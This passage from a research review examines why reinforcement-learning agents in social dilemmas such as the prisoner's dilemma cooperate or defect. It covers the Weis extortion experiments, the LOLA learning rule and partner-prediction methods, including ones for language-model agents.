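An agent may not use the information because doing so would add little reward. In the ten-round game, tit-for-tat averages 19.5 points without knowing the co-player's type, while an agent that uses the type to choose between always cooperating and always defecting averages 20. The agent's influence over its partner may also matter, since Mon-Williams and colleagues found partners' speeds harder to decode from an agent that couldn't assign their jobs. The researcher can measure how much the information helps by training a copy of the agent that receives it as an input and comparing the two agents' rewards.

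This comparison can underestimate the value of extra information, because learning agents sometimes use it badly. Yang and colleagues' own method scored 249.0 when agents saw only the squares around them and 256.2 when they trained and played with a full view of the kitchen, so the full view seems to have helped little. But two older methods did worse with the full view, one falling from 163.3 to 143.3 and the other from 165.5 to 103.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that these scores fell because the agents had trained with partners that could see everything, and then met test partners that sometimes had to search or wait.

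An agent may leave information about its co-player's type unused because a simpler cue works almost as well. An agent that copies its co-player's last move doesn't need to know the co-player's type, and it cooperates well until one of them makes a mistake. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. An agent that acted on the belief that its co-player reciprocates could forgive the mistake. In this case, the agent's failure to use the information would explain a partial failure to cooperate.

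The information might be just as decodable from an untrained network. If so, decoding it from the trained agent isn't evidence that the agent learned it during training, although a new head could still use it. The agent may also use the information even if an intervention suggests it doesn't, because the intervention can miss the direction the policy depends on or leave a second copy intact.

Finally, defection may be the best response to the current co-players. Let $\pi_-$ be their frozen policies, and let $V(\pi,\pi_-)$ be the reward of policy $\pi$ when it plays with them. The agent's regret is

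$$\max_{\pi}V(\pi,\pi_-)-V(\pi_w,\pi_-),$$

the reward it could gain by changing only its own policy. Over ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two unconditional defectors earn 10 points each and have no regret, although two cooperators would earn 30 each. An unconditional defector that plays with tit-for-tat earns 14 when it could have earned 32, so its regret is 18. Training has clearly failed the second agent on its own terms. Each agent in the defecting pair has the best policy available to it, and only a change by both would help.

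In larger games, nobody can compute the maximum exactly. Training a fresh agent against the frozen co-players gives a lower bound on the regret, which can show that the agent is making a mistake but can't rule one out.

### Agents that defected because they knew whom they faced

The experiments by Weis and colleagues are the best evidence that information and capacity together don't guarantee cooperation. Weis and colleagues didn't probe the agents, so the results cover only what information the agents received and how they behaved, not what their hidden states represented.

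In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection pays 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Each agent has a recurrent network with 128 units. In the mixed pool, an agent plays half its 100-round games with another learning agent and half with random fixed strategies, and it has to infer from the moves which kind of co-player it faces.

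Weis and colleagues trained agents in two ways. One was the standard actor-critic method. In the other, which they call predictive policy improvement, the network learns to predict the next observation, reward and action. The agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then chooses action $a$ after history $x$ with a probability

$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto p(a\mid x)\,e^{\beta\hat Q(x,a)} .$$

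Here $p$ is the network's prediction of its own next action, $\hat Q$ is the simulated future reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that reward shifts the choice. The network then trains on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats. On average over ten random seeds, agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other with both methods.

Without the fixed strategies, the agents defected. For the predictive method, however, Weis and colleagues also replaced the initial training games between fixed strategies with games of random moves, so this comparison changed two things at once.

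The agents that defected despite training in the mixed pool received a description of their co-player at the start of each episode. The description contained the log probability of each action in every situation if the co-player was a fixed strategy, and was all zeros if the co-player was a learning agent.

Neither lack of information nor lack of capacity plausibly explains their defection. The network could have ignored the description and played like the agents that never received one, so the cause must be what training did with the same network. The agents did use the information, though. They could use the description to choose the best reply to each fixed strategy, and the zeros to recognise a learner and defect.

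### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation in the mixed pool by a sequence of pressures, which they tested separately.

An agent trained only with fixed strategies learned to infer its co-player's strategy during the episode and move towards the best response, with no change to its weights. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of this adaptive agent, then learned extortion, rewarding its co-player just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When trained with the actor-critic method, the new agent earned about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point that steady mutual cooperation yields. Its irregular play suggests that it was partly exploiting weaknesses specific to that frozen network.

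A simple strategy shows how extortion works. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose an extortioner cooperates with probability 0.8 after its co-player cooperated, and always defects after its co-player defected. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction $q$ of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction $0.8q$. Their average payoffs are

$$\text{co-player: } 2(0.8q)-q=0.6q,\qquad \text{extortioner: } 2q-0.8q=1.2q .$$

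The co-player does best by always cooperating, even though it then earns 0.6 per round and the extortioner earns 1.2. An agent that adapts to get more reward will therefore end up being exploited.

When two of these extortioners meet, they soon stop cooperating. Each sometimes defects after the other cooperates, and once both defect, neither cooperates again. But each could now gain by cooperating more. Cooperating one extra time loses an agent 1 point but raises the probability that the other cooperates in the next round from 0 to 0.8, which gains it 1.6 points on average.

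The trained agents behaved similarly. When Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other, both cooperated more, first within episodes and then across training as their weights changed. With the predictive method, the agents ended up cooperating. With the actor-critic method, some runs reached cooperation but later returned to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

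An agent in the mixed pool has to adapt to fixed strategies during an episode, which makes it open to extortion. Through weight updates, the same agent also learns to extort other agents that adapt.

### Why the description removed the pressure

Without a description, one policy has to serve both halves of the pool. Training maximises

$$\tfrac12V_{\text{fixed}}(\pi)+\tfrac12V_{\text{learner}}(\pi),$$

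so the habit of adapting, which pays off against fixed strategies, carries over to games with other learners. With the description, the agent can follow one policy for fixed strategies and another for learners, and training can improve each separately. The policy for learners then faces almost the same problem as an agent that trains only with another learner. That problem led to defection too.

This account would explain why the two changes had the same result, but the two policies aren't completely separate because they share weights. Weis and colleagues conclude more generally that having to infer the co-player's strategy is critical. They don't report whether the agents that received descriptions lost the ability to adapt to learners.

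Two experiments could test this explanation. One would pair a trained agent with a fixed strategy but give the agent the row of zeros that normally indicates a learner. If the explanation is right, the agent should adapt poorly. The other would tell agents only whether the co-player is a learner, with no details of the fixed strategies. This should still cause mutual defection, because that information is enough to separate the two policies.

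Weis and colleagues' agents that trained only with another learner may never have learned to represent a co-player's strategy, or they may represent it and defect anyway. Probing these agents, agents from the mixed pool and untrained networks on the same recorded games would help to tell which is true.

### Changing the learning rule

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, had earlier obtained cooperation by changing how agents learn. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy consists of five cooperation probabilities, so every agent can represent tit-for-tat. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two agents' policy parameters, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected rewards. A naive learner changes $\theta^1$ in the direction that most increases $V^1$, as though the other agent would stay the same. The new rule, LOLA, increases the reward that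 the agent expects after the other agent has taken one learning step:

$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 .$$

Here $\nabla$ is the rate of change with respect to the parameters beside it, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the two agents' step sizes. The last term multiplies the effect of agent 2's policy on agent 1's reward by the effect of agent 1's policy on the direction in which agent 2 learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 benefits if agent 2 cooperates more, and agent 2 learns to cooperate more if agent 1 reciprocates. The last term therefore pushes agent 1 towards reciprocity.

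Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs with each learning rule. On their measure of how closely play matched tit-for-tat, LOLA agents scored 81.0 percent and naive learners 20.8 percent. LOLA agents earned an average of −1.06 per round and naive learners −1.98, in a game where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2. Both groups had the same policies available, so capacity can't explain the difference.

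They also trained small recurrent networks on the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent gets a point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

LOLA agents had an additional advantage because their learning rule uses the other agent's parameters. When they had to estimate those parameters from the other agent's behaviour, about 60 percent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. Agents that estimate the parameters are the fairer comparison with naive learners, and their benefit is much smaller.

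*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) interprets the original LOLA result as showing that self-interested agents can reach socially optimal outcomes with the right learning rule. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA, and that it can move agents away from otherwise stable solutions. If cooperation fades after a researcher resumes training with LOLA, the learning rule itself may be responsible.

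A later method, Advantage Alignment, has produced selective cooperation in language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model with eight random seeds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents earned nearly the full cooperative payoff with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and defected against unconditional defectors.

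### Teaching agents about their partners

If a new head can't imitate a cooperative policy but the whole network can, the agent may need a better representation of its partner. Researchers can train that representation directly with labels from the simulator. This is most promising when agents share a reward, because a better-informed agent then has no incentive to exploit its partner. In a social dilemma, extra information can make things worse, as it did for Weis and colleagues' agents.

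Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues tried this in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using a game where two partners earn more when one of them is close to a target and an adversary is far from it. No agent is told which of two landmarks is the target. The partners observe a weighted sum of their distances to it, while the adversary has to infer it from how they move. Each agent learned to predict the target and how strongly each agent's distance from it affected the reward, so the labels included part of the payoff structure. The partners' average reward rose from 1.889 to 2.209 when all agents, including the adversary, learned these predictions, and to 2.760 when the partners were also rewarded for predicting the others' beliefs. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they come from five seeds in one simple environment.

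Yang and colleagues' 2026 method, PIP, is more elaborate. It gives the agent a separate recurrent network that learns to predict where the partner is, where it will be up to 20 steps later, and what it will do. The labels come from recorded training games, and during play the network receives only the agent's observations. The network's state feeds into the policy, but training on the task reward doesn't change the network. PIP also trains the agent with more varied artificial partners, so both changes contribute to its total improvement. The average rewards below are from one kitchen with 12 unfamiliar partners.

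| | Ordinary training partners | More varied training partners |
|---|---|---|
| **No partner predictions** | 163.3 | 181.6 |
| **Partner predictions** | 183.1 | 249.0 |

The predictions added about 20 points with ordinary partners and 67 with more varied ones. The standard errors are between 9 and 12 points, so the smaller gain could be chance, but the larger one is much less likely to be. Learning to predict partners may be most useful when an agent has trained with varied partners.

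Yang and colleagues also added prediction outputs to the ordinary agent's own hidden state instead of using a separate network. The agent's reward fell from 163.3 to 88.7, and enlarging the network as well raised it only to 96.0. They compare these figures with 249.0, but 183.1 is probably a fairer comparison because they built these agents on the older method. The agents also predicted somewhat different things. Even so, the drop suggests that training a hidden state to contain information about the partner can interfere with the policy that depends on it.

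Their test gave encouraging evidence that the policy uses the predictions. Removing the prediction network's message changed the agent's actions most after the partner had gone out of sight, and less once the partner had been away for a long time. It also reduced reward most with the partners that were hidden most often. We would expect these results if the policy uses the message for information about a partner it can't see.

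Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) applied a similar idea to language-model agents in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*. In a task where two agents build a bridge from opposite sides, the success rate was 80.6 percent without the added belief network, 89.3 percent when that network learned to predict the partner's actions, and 94.4 percent when it also learned to predict hidden facts about the task. The standard deviations are around 10 points. The belief network also receives structured information that the baseline lacks, and Chen and colleagues report no version with the network but without the labels. The results therefore can't show how much of the gain came from learning to predict the partner.

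More accurate beliefs about a partner don't help if the agent doesn't act on them in time. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, compared two language-model agents in a cooking game. The agents were about equally accurate at identifying what their partner was doing (0.79 and 0.78 in an open kitchen). But at decision points where its estimate was correct, one agent still chose or continued an unsuitable task 41 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other. The agent with the lower rate dropped its task and replanned whenever its partner's actions contradicted its estimate.

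In the open kitchen with one group of partners, the average reward was 1,080 without the belief estimate and 1,190 when the planner received it only as text. It was 1,405 when the estimate only triggered new planning, and 1,533 when it did both. The standard deviations exceed 400, so the exact differences are uncertain. Goel and colleagues did not change the language model's weights, so the gains suggest that the model could often choose a suitable task if prompted at the right moment. In a kitchen that forced the partners to depend on each other, the planner itself seems to have been the main obstacle, because even the better agent acted against a correct estimate at 42 percent of decision points, compared with 47 percent for the other.
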